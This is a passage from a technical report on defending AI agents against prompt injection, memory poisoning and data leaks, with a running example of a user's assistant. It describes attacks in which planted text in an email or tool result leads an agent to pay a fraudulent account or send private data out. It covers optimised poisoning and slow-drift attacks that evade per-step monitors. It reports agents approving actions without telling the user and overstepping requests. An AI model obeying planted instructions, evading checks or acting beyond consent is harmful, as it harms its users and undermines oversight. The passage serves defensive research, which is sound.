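The design leaves prompt injection to other defences, which makes it a poor fit for case C. When the owner approves the release of certain records, the formal definition moves the recipient into the trusted group, and a separate rule allows all writes to trusted recipients. A developer should therefore make sure that approval to release one record doesn't allow the release of the others.

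In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, code checks the policy before each tool call. This contradicts another claim by Shim and colleagues, that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model.

### Labels in later sessions

An agent with memory needs labels that outlast the task. According to Stanley and colleagues, CaMeL tracks labels through a single program and FIDES through a single task. However, the formal model behind FIDES labels the data that tools write to storage, so a developer could extend it to memory by saving each label with its item. FlowSeal registers a summary as a new record with the restrictions of its sources. This would also suit long-term memory, but FlowSeal's benchmarks test one conversation at a time.

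GAAP goes furthest, keeping a permanent log of every private item it sends out, including the recipient and the time. When a service returns data, GAAP assumes that the data may contain anything it previously sent to that service, unless the tool's description rules this out. In one demonstration, the user allowed the agent to copy a private file into a remote database. A later task required the agent to read the database and email the results. GAAP asked the user whether the recipient was allowed to see the file, even though the new request didn't mention the file.

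For private data, this closes the gap that TMA-NM leaves with tools that store data, but the log covers only what passed through GAAP. If Mara enters her treatment in the calendar herself, GAAP can trace the data only to the calendar. The log and the list of private items that each service might return also keep growing.

The write gate's record for a memory already has a field for permitted readers. If recall loads that field along with the text, the outbound check can use the label even months after the program assigned it.

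### Reducing label creep

Hiding values and tracking them separately both slow label creep. Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, so that a sensitive record affects only the agent that reads it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with thousands of artificial tasks and no language models. Some tool calls introduced sensitive data, and any agent that received the data kept the sensitive label. The researchers measured the loss of utility as the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under the sensitive label.

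Agents that could contact each other directly lost the least, because every intermediary picks up the labels of the data it passes on. The density of direct links correlated with the loss at −0.96. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the loss, compared with an ideal layout. Using more agents reduced the loss, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents.

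More agents also mean more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, $n$ agents have $n(n-1)/2$ links, so 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that each link could leak data.

Even the ideal layout didn't remove the problem. If Mara had separate agents for health and scheduling, the scheduling agent would still need the fact about Tuesdays, which has the treatment record's label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that better layouts can't replace declassification. Their measure probably overstates the loss, since it counts every call made under a sensitive label, including many that a real policy would allow.

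Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that tries to identify which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages. If the client's email doesn't need the treatment record, the rewritten version can be sent. The method requires extra model calls and doesn't help when the response depends on the restricted message.

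Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence numerically. They make small changes to the model's internal representation of one passage and calculate how much the output would shift. Near the given prompt, they approximate the model by a channel that turns a random change $U$ into $AU+N$, where $N$ is noise and the matrix $A$ describes how strongly the output reacts. If $U$ has variance $\tau$ in every direction, the information that the output carries about the change is

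$$I=\tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I_s+\tau AA^{\top}\right),$$

where $I_s$ is the identity matrix. If the output doesn't react at all, $A$ is zero and so is the information. In their example, an agent recommends a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction. The instruction contributed 82 bits to the recommendation, the employer's criteria 27, and the neutral text 16.

Across three benchmarks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows. It works best as a first filter, with a small language model checking the passages it flags. This combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge, at less than one eightieth of the cost. A computer-checked proof shows that, for small changes around one prompt, the score doesn't underestimate the true flow. Replacing "hospital" with "gym" may be too large a change for the proof to cover. The developer also has to choose a threshold, and a flow below it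 could still reveal a yes-or-no answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about its sources, and lists how finely to label a model's context as an unsolved problem.

The remaining remedy is to release a specific fact on purpose. *Agent libOS* (2026) summarises research on declassification, which classifies release rules by what they release, who may authorise it, where it may happen and when. Mara's rule could release the words "unavailable on Tuesday", on her own authority, in scheduling emails to this client, until her treatment ends. Code can easily enforce a rule this narrow because it can insert the approved words itself. If the rule instead released "whatever the client needs to know", the model would again be deciding what to release.

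### Allowlists, network restrictions and scanning

Many developers will start with simpler controls that don't need labels on the data. A recipient allowlist limits whom the agent can write to. A network restriction limits which servers or services it can contact. Scanning, which security products often call data loss prevention, searches outgoing text for sensitive content.

| Control | What it examines | Case B: treatment mentioned to the client | Case C: private data sent to an outsider |
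|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient allowlist | The address | Passes, because the client is a known contact | Blocked, unless the outsider is on the list |
| Network restriction | The server or service | Passes, because the agent may send email | Blocked for an unlisted website; passes by email |
| Scanning | The wording | Passes, unless the scanner recognises it | Blocked only if the scanner recognises it |
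| Reader-set check | The permissions on the data | **Blocked** | **Blocked** |

The allowlist probably gives the most protection for the effort of the three simpler controls. It is easy to build and understand, and in Lan and colleagues' small experiment a list of permitted domains stopped every leak. The list needs to be protected from changes by the agent. If an email can get the agent to add a contact, and the gate permits every contact, an attacker needs only that one extra step to get around the allowlist. The list also has to cover every kind of recipient in the inventory of outbound paths.

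A network restriction helps against web requests that an agent has no reason to make, but it doesn't distinguish between emails. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the restriction permits email, a prompt injection can still send data out in a plausible message. CaMeL's checks on individual calls are meant to complement the restriction.

Scanning works best for data with a fixed form, such as card numbers and passwords. But even a social security number can get through, as the swapped one in GAAP's tests fooled two language models because it was where a phone number belonged. Information about Mara's treatment has no fixed form. The assistant could write that she is "on the ward until four" or "having her infusion" without using any word from the stored record.

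Shim and colleagues explain why more advanced scanners have similar trouble. Pattern matching checks only the surface of the text. Another method converts texts to lists of numbers and measures how close they are, but closeness is a poor indicator of leakage when a message is short or reworded. Their own checking model does better because it can read the protected records alongside the outgoing text, but they still name paraphrase as its main weakness. When an agent discloses something by deleting the false entries from a list, the outgoing message may contain nothing an ordinary scanner can detect.

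DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, argues that an output filter may recognise a private value but can't establish how the agent arrived at a total or a summary. The group asked two leading models whether database queries broke a tax rule. Half the queries did, and the models were right at most 50% of the time, no better than guessing. One of them rejected every query. The group's own system rewrites each query so that the database enforces the rule as it runs, which added about 0.1 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond query. So far the rules apply only within database queries, but DAPLab plans to extend them to data that moves between tool calls or across several turns.

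Scanning is still worth adding after the label check, because it can catch a password that entered memory without a label.

### What labels can't settle

A recipient may be allowed to see a record it doesn't need. Suppose Mara asks the assistant to email the hospital about parking. The hospital may read her health record, so the check would allow an email that included her whole medical history. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models often make this kind of mistake. Smaller records with separate labels would help, and so would permissions limited to a purpose. GAAP's saved permissions name only the data and the recipient, so if Mara lets the airline have her passport number for one booking, the airline can receive it in later tasks too.

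Intersecting reader sets also fails when a combination is more sensitive than its parts. If the search company may see each of Mara's trip queries, the rule lets it see all of them, whatever they reveal together. Denning's original model allows a combination to have a stricter class than its parts, but somebody has to anticipate which combinations need one.

The opposite error, blocking data that is safe to release, is also common. An average over a thousand patients may be harmless even though each patient's record is private, yet intersecting the records' reader sets would forbid almost everyone from seeing it. DAPLab's rules can handle this case by requiring that a published figure combine data from a minimum number of people.

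Labels also have no effect after delivery, as *Agent libOS* notes. If Mara allows the assistant to email one client about her treatment and the client forwards the email to a colleague, the forwarded message doesn't pass through any gate on her side.

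## Asking the user to approve a memory or a release

Several of the controls described so far require a decision from Mara. The write gate quarantines Norden's new account number until she confirms it, TMA-NM blocks the payment unless she authorises that exact action, and GAAP pauses until she decides whether a recipient may have a piece of data. These exceptions are necessary because suppliers do change banks and clients sometimes need private information. But if Mara clicks "Allow" without reading, the system will accept a false account number on her authority.

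### What makes an approval meaningful

Mara can judge a request only if she can see where the information came from, exactly what the assistant will send or store, who will receive it, and what will happen as a result. Ordinary code should fill in these details from the proposed call and its labels, because a prompt injection can make the model write a misleading description. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* recommends showing the labels because an attacker can't change them.

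| | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | "Pay Norden's invoice? Yes / Always" | "Pay 4,800 euros to account X? The number comes from an email you received on 3 March, and nobody has confirmed it. Your earlier payments to Norden went to account W. You may not get the money back. Ring Norden on the number in your contacts before you approve. Pay once / Don't pay" |
| Email to the client | "Send email about Tuesday's meeting? Yes / Always" | "Send this to the client's address, shown here in full? 'I have hospital treatment on Tuesdays. Could we meet on Wednesday at two?' At present only you may see the first sentence. You can't take it back. Send the second sentence only / Send as written / Don't send" |

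The poor payment request is accurate but leaves out the change of account. Mara asked for the payment, so she has no reason to refuse. The better email request also offers a version without the medical reason.

A request to store something needs the same information, but the consequences of approving it come in later sessions. Mara can see what she is agreeing to if the prompt is "Use account X for all future payments to Norden?" rather than "Remember Norden's new account?", which sounds harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action.

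The program should display the request in a window that tool results can't write to, and accept an answer only from a button in that window. In the Gemini demonstration, an ordinary "yes" in the chat set off a memory write, so a word in the conversation is poor evidence of consent. The program should mark any outside text in the window, such as a sender's chosen name, as a quotation. Otherwise a fraudster could call himself "Norden (verified by your bank)" and the user could think the program had confirmed it.

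Each approval should cover one specific action and lapse if anything in the tool call changes, as TMA-NM's single-use authorisation does. Just before sending an email, the program has to compare the text and recipients in the call with those the user approved.

### How much a better request helps

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer reviewed 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In the paper's main example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. The agent has copied the individual rows into the file it is about to send, but the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

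| What the request contained | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | **24.2%** | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9 percentage point reduction in unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

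In a test where half the actions were unsafe, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones even with the best approval request. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, they approved 7 out of 30 such actions with either of the two most detailed requests. Norden's number could have such a history if it went from an email into a summary and then into the address book. Naming the original email is probably better than listing every step.

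### How quickly people stop reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

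In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, researchers replaced one permission prompt in a coding session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own files. The lower stakes might explain the low overall rate, but they don't readily explain the decline over a session.

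In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and prompts that showed a command but not its effect contributed to 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, so a program shouldn't conclude from Mara's past clicks that she trusts it.

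Interrupting people helps them notice risks, mainly when they can check the problem easily. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants work with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a risk with a static notice, compared with 20% with a persistent reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted their work. On a cover-letter task, the alert raised the rate from 6.3% to 40%, but on an email task only from 9.3% to 15%. Participants who missed the attack despite the stronger warnings often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system.

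This is a good reason to show Norden's old and new account numbers side by side. Mara can then spot a change at a glance, whereas a general warning about fraud would leave her to find the old number herself.

### What current products ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and could open Gmail without asking. Claude's chat app had a setting called "Needs approval", but a model sometimes gave the approval without telling the user, for example when Claude created an email draft. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

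These defaults change quickly. In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for Claude Code on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. By November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in automatic review mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Michael and Roesner studied permissions for actions, not for memory writes. In the 2025 demonstration, Gemini showed its notice after saving the item, so the user could delete the memory but not refuse it.

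### Planning so that fewer requests are needed

If people pay less attention as requests accumulate, making fewer requests also improves security. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two ways to measure this and introduces Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES.

Let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of calls in the agent's run on task $i$ that fail the label policy and therefore need a person's approval. If $S$ is the set of successfully completed tasks out of $n$, then

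$$\text{load}=\sum_{i\in S}v(\tau_i),\qquad \text{TCR@}k=\frac{|\{i\in S: v(\tau_i)\le k\}|}{n}.$$

The load is the total number of requests. TCR@$k$ is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ requests each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without asking anyone.

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies that its calls must satisfy. It may read a hidden email too early, which makes its context untrusted, and every consequential call after that needs the user's approval. Prudentia gives the planner each tool's policy and the current label of its context. It also instructs the planner to use a planning tool before opening a hidden text, to record why the text is needed and which calls will follow.

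The planner can then choose which approvals to request. Suppose an email contains ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. The agent can ask the user to endorse the email once, or open it without endorsement and ask for approval ten times. If no consequential call will follow, the agent can open the email without asking. Ordinary code, not the planner, still checks the labels and decides whether a call needs approval.

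The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Agent | GPT-5: requests | Done without a request | Done overall | GPT-4o: requests | Done without a request | Done overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% |
| Approval only when labels fail the policy | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% |
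| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% | **7.8** | **50.3%** | 56.3% |
| Prudentia | **7.3** | **72.7%** | **80.0%** | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many requests as FIDES and completed slightly more tasks, but with the older GPT-4o it needed three times as many requests. With two small reasoning models, the reduction was smaller than with GPT-5. Prudentia needed 16.4 requests to FIDES's 18.8 with o3-mini, and 19.2 to 36.8 with o4-mini. Planning around labels seems to need a model that reasons well.

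On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, Prudentia needed no user approvals and no attack succeeded. This was an easy test of autonomy, because the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text.

Because of the extra planning, Prudentia cost between 3.9 and 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, about twice as much as FIDES. An agent that only checked labels cost between 0.4 and 1.1 cents per task.

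No people took part in these tests, so the researchers assumed that a user would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. The studies of habituation give little reason to expect this. The load is also only a count of requests and doesn't reflect how hard they are to judge. To endorse the email with ten tasks, Mara would have to read all of it, and if she overlooked an eleventh instruction, it would become trusted too. An endorsed memory item stays trusted in later sessions, so it is safer for her to endorse only the account number she has checked.

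Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for private data. The researchers left out declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and they preferred to have the user approve individual calls. Their policy allows an outbound call without approval if the context is trusted, so in case B Prudentia would send the email about Mara's treatment without asking her. A developer who wants the user to be asked in such cases has to require the reader-set check in trusted contexts too.

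### Choosing a form of approval

| Form | Exceptions it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One-time approval | A payment to a new account, or a private fact in one message | Mara gets too many requests and stops reading them |
| Standing permission | The same data going repeatedly to the same recipient | The rule covers more than she intended, or outlives its purpose |
| Review by a second model | Frequent actions that are easy to undo | The model mistakes earlier consent for consent to this action |
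| Batch review | New preferences and low-risk facts | The assistant uses an item before Mara reviews it |

**Standing permissions.** In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, and people whose approval prompts were screened by a model blocked 54%. People who set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four categories of action blocked only 40%.

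The rules decided few cases on their own, because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". People with rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were shown, compared with 40.3% for people who reviewed everything. For example, 17 of 23 people with rules let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 who reviewed everything. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel protected. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, and those participants saw only the actions that their own rules had left open.

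Standing permissions work better when they are narrow. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, ties each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary instead of a whole tool. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had rules that in practice allowed almost any command. Mara can safely give the agent standing permission to send the client the words "unavailable on Tuesday", but permission to email the client anything would also let the agent disclose the treatment.

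Claude Code's automatic reviewer is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and instructions in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. The reviewer first does a quick check to flag doubtful calls, then reasons about the ones it flagged.

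In tests reported by Anthropic, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary calls, and the second step reduced that rate to 0.4%. But the complete process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

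If tool results are withheld in case A, the reviewer would see Mara's request to pay Norden and a payment to account X, but nothing showing that the account number came from an unverified email. The program would have to supply the origin label separately. In case B, the reviewer could still compare Mara's request with the email and question the medical detail.

**One-time approvals** are still the best choice when an error is hard to reverse or affects someone else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic review for all his own coding but goes back to approving actions one by one when the work affects other teams. Mara could do the same for new payees and for messages that contain private facts.

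**Batch review** would give her a list of new memories at a quiet moment, perhaps once a week. Researchers appear to have tested this very little, so the case for it is mostly reasoning. Users reject Claude Code's plans at a high rate, which suggests that people may examine a proposal more closely than a stream of small prompts, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

The list should group items by source and put changed facts first, with the old value beside the new one. An item should stay untrusted until Mara reviews it, so that it can't lead to a payment or an outbound call. Payment details and standing instructions should get their own requests, because she could easily miss one among thirty notes about meeting times. An "Approve all" button would bring back the original problem. Items should expire if Mara ignores the list, though she may then have to repeat a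 preference.

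## Testing the controls, tracing a failure and removing bad memory

A developer who has added labels, gates and approval requests still has to test whether they work together over weeks of use. When one fails, someone has to trace the wrong payment or leaked fact back to a memory item, then remove that item and every copy of it.

### A test that spans several sessions

An ordinary security test checks what an agent does right after it receives a hostile email. In case A, however, the assistant reads the email in one session and prepares the payment weeks later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in such attacks the poisoning is over before the later action begins, so a check on a single turn can't cover both.

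The procedure below extends the two-session method that Dash and colleagues used in MPBench. It needs simulated payment and email services, so that a failed test doesn't cost anyone money.

1. Fill a test account with several weeks of invented but ordinary history, including Norden's correct account number. Save a copy of the store so that every run starts from the same state.
2. Put a marked item in a tool result, such as an invoice email with an account number that appears nowhere else. Give the assistant a normal task that makes it open the email.
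3. End the session. Search everything the next session could load for the number or a reworded version of the claim, and note the labels on each copy.
4. Run unrelated tasks in new sessions. Search the store again after each one, because merging and summarising can create more copies.
5. In another new session, ask the assistant to pay Norden's invoice. Record what recall loaded, which calls the assistant proposed, what the gate decided and what data left the system by any path.
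6. Restore the saved store and repeat the run without the marked item.

The last step is a control run. If the assistant pays the wrong account in both runs, the marked item wasn't the cause. *BMA* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the memory formed, the agent retrieved it, it drove the target action, and the result passed checks against matched runs. By this measure, 11.0% of attacks succeeded against representative memory controls. When permission to act depended on an item's origin, 2.0% succeeded, and 92.1% of legitimate actions still went through.

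Recording each stage also shows which controls the test reached. If the write gate rejects the email, the test doesn't show whether the payment check works. So the developer should also place a marked item directly in the store, as the installation script did in the Claude Code demonstration, and check whether the later controls stop it.

The waiting period in step 4 should vary, because the attack in the Trojan Hippo study still worked after 100 ordinary sessions. In an article in Stuff, a researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack trajectories that he conducted with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They tested chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor triggers could evade checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions, which is another reason to vary the waiting period. Some agents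 looked more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next, before the attack developed fully, so one clean check halfway through does not justify ending a test. The article gives no success rates, so it helps with designing tests but not with estimating risk.

Case B needs a version without an attacker. The tester tells the assistant in private about an invented course of treatment, waits several sessions, then asks it to email a client, move a calendar event and search for a hotel. This marked fact should be realistic, because summaries in the Workday study left out random codes, which are unlike the facts people want to protect. A person or a model then has to check every outbound call for paraphrases of it. One task should involve a recipient who needs the fact, such as the hospital, so the test also detects an assistant that never shares anything.

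Another useful test is to run the agent with a long, harmless history that has nothing planted in it and compare the results with those from an empty store. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, study what they call temporal memory contamination, in which memory from harmless tasks affects the agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones.

Every test set needs legitimate tasks that resemble the attacks. In some runs, Norden should actually change banks, Mara should confirm the new account number by phone, and the payment should go through. A gate that blocks everything lets through 0% of attacks, but it also fails every legitimate task.

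A clean result also needs enough runs behind it. If $n$ independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Twenty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 14%. A developer needs about 300 such runs to claim a rate below 1%.

### What MemoryDojo found in five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests five open-source memory systems in this way. Its benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of tasks in separate sessions that share one memory. In 93, all the tasks come from one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains and run for up to 60 sessions. The last 31 use the same mixed tasks but start with about 48 recorded conversations in memory.

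The attacker only adds text to one tool result, once. The attacker's goals, such as sending a certain email, transferring 10 dollars or recommending a certain hotel, are harmless stand-ins for real attacks. After each session, the program passes the request, tool results and answer to the memory system, which stores them in its own way. The program leaves out any recalled memories so that they aren't automatically stored again.

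Yang and colleagues measure each stage separately. Insertion is the share of runs in which a model judge finds the planted content in the store, whether exact, reworded or partial. Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which recall loads such content. They call retrieval persistence when recall loads the original item, and propagation when it loads a copy created in a later session.

Behavioural reach replaces the usual attack success rate. Let $z_{j,t}=1$ if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in session $t$ of run $j$, and let $t_{0,j}$ be the session with the planted text. For a set $\mathcal D$ of runs, where run $j$ has $T_j$ sessions,

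$$\text{BR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_{t>t_{0,j}}z_{j,t}\ge 1\Big],\qquad \text{BRT}=\frac{\sum_j\sum_{t>t_{0,j}}z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j-t_{0,j})}.$$

BR is the share of runs in which the attack worked on at least one later task, and BRT is the share of all later tasks on which it worked. Both exclude the session in which the agent first read the text.

The next table gives results for single-domain runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain attack and the second is for an attack that another model optimised against that memory system.

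| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Later tasks affected (BRT) | Runs affected (BR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → **71.0%** |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → **9.3%** | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → **46.3%** | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
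| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

The paper's headline gain from optimisation, 2% to 31%, is in percentage points of BRT. Graphiti had the smallest gain, at 1.6 points, and Letta the largest, at 31. The share of runs affected rose by up to 34 points.

Finding the planted text in the store did not reliably predict what happened later. Graphiti stored the text almost every time, but its search returns short facts about relationships between things instead of the original text. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the attacker's text word for word, but the search results omitted it. Mem0 lost much of the content earlier, probably because it extracts facts from each session instead of keeping the whole record.

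The agent's behaviour in the session when it read the text was an equally poor guide to what it did later. With the optimised attack on Mem0, the agent carried out the attacker's goal immediately in only 9.7% of runs but did so later in 39.8%. A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the later cases.

The planted content also spread. With optimised attacks, 37% to 63% of the sessions that recalled the planted content, depending on the memory system, loaded at least one copy that a later session had written or altered. Deleting only the original item would have left those copies in place.

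*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a well-known earlier attack reached a 70% success rate "under idealized conditions", and that its robustness in realistic deployments had received little study. In MemoryDojo's mixed-domain runs, how full the memory was made a large difference. The optimised attack affected between 2.7% and 14.3% of later tasks when memory started empty, and between 0% and 5.3% when it already held the recorded conversations. Letta had the worst result with empty memory and the best with the conversations loaded, when its retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8% and the attack never worked.

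The lower rates per task can still add up. Memora's 5.3% of tasks were spread over 45% of its runs, so a long-term user could easily encounter the attack at least once.

The memory systems ranked differently with three other models, although Graphiti always had the lowest BRT. Yang and colleagues compared complete products, which load different amounts of text, so the results can't show which design choice caused the differences. They also didn't test any defences. Once they release the code, a developer could use the rates as a baseline and run the same trajectories with the write gate and labels switched on.

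### Finding the memory that caused an action

Suppose Mara's 4,800 euros have gone to the wrong account. The developer traces the payment back through the items in the context to the tool result that supplied the account number.

When a stored document causes a failure, people may first blame the model. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this the Misattribution Gap. In their experiments, three agents shared one document store and wrote business reports. Someone had uploaded a document that looked like company policy. The agents followed it and included customer or patient identifiers that the reports should have left out. Retraining the model would leave the document in place, so the problem would return.

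Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods of fault attribution to 64 such failures, all caused by the document. One method attributed all 64 to the model. The paper's abstract refers to "the attribution system", but that result comes from one method, so it doesn't show that every kind of analysis fails. Ahad and colleagues also argue that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same session logs, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by auditing the model. That argument seems to hold only if the logs don't record what the agents recalled. In 59 of 65 valid test entries, the agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority, so an investigator who read the reasoning would have had a strong lead.

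The proposed remedy is to remove memory entries and see whether the behaviour changes. This identified the responsible entry 87.5% of the time with no false alarms, whereas a method that looked for suspicious content never found it. The tests used open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

The idea can be written as an effect for each recalled item $i$. If $m$ is everything the agent recalled and $a$ is the payment, then

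$$\Delta_i=\Pr(a\mid m)-\Pr(a\mid m\setminus\{i\}).$$

A large $\Delta_i$ means the payment depended on the item. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing $K$ items this way takes $K$ replays of the whole task. Testing ten recalled items, with five replays for each to allow for randomness, takes 50 replays.

The method can also fail when memory contains copies. If both the note about Norden's email and Friday's summary contain the new number, removing either one leaves the other, so the measured effect of each removal is close to zero. In MemoryDojo's optimised runs, the original and a later copy appeared together in 20% to 53% of the sessions that recalled planted content. The developer should therefore remove everything that came from the same email together, which is possible only if the store has kept the links between items.

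*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes NeuroTaint, which does this kind of tracing from the log. It runs after calls have been made, so it doesn't stop them. It builds a graph of how content moved from outside sources through tools and memory, and saves the graph between sessions so that a recalled item keeps its link to its source. It then checks each sensitive call, such as an email or a payment, for three kinds of influence.

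Copied content is the easiest to find. NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with the source by shared words and by similarity of meaning, so it could match a treatment record with an email about "a standing medical commitment". If nothing matches, it removes or changes the source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. This matters in case C, where a planted note might determine who receives the data without appearing in the message. Either kind of influence can pass through memory, and NeuroTaint uses the saved graph to connect the two sessions.

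Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. Of the flows it reported, 92.1% were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its combined score (F1) was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The gap is less surprising because they wrote the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets, and FIDES is designed to block calls, not investigate them. The audit took 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. NeuroTaint reports that a source influenced a call, but a person still has to decide whether the influence was harmful.

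A simpler approach would be to search the log for a pattern that suggests an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied one such pattern, in which the agent recalls something from memory and then sends a message. If the attacker's address exists only in memory, and the agent can reach memory only through a logged tool call, a successful attack must leave this pattern. Leong found no exceptions in 289 successful attacks.

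Harmless work leaves the same pattern. When Mara asks for an email to a client, the assistant looks up the client and writes to them. Across 13 models, the pattern flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alerts would be genuine. Checking for outside recipients didn't solve the problem, because it flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders. Requiring both the pattern and an outside recipient still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter. Leong has withdrawn that advice and now describes the pattern as a precondition for an attack, not a sign of malice.

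The pattern disappears when the framework loads memory automatically, because the agent makes no tool call. In a test with GPT-4.1, it appeared in all 39 successful attacks in which the agent called a memory tool and in none of the 57 in which the framework supplied the memory. It would also be missing in Hermes, which loads its memory automatically. Leong proposes logging every retrieval as a separate event, whether the agent or the framework started it. Standard formats for agent logs already support such events.

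### What the log has to record

The methods above fail without the right records, most of which nobody can reconstruct later. To trace case A from the payment back to the email, a developer needs roughly the following records.

| Event | Fields to record | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result arrives | Session, time, tool, sender, unchanged content or a link to it | What did the assistant actually read? |
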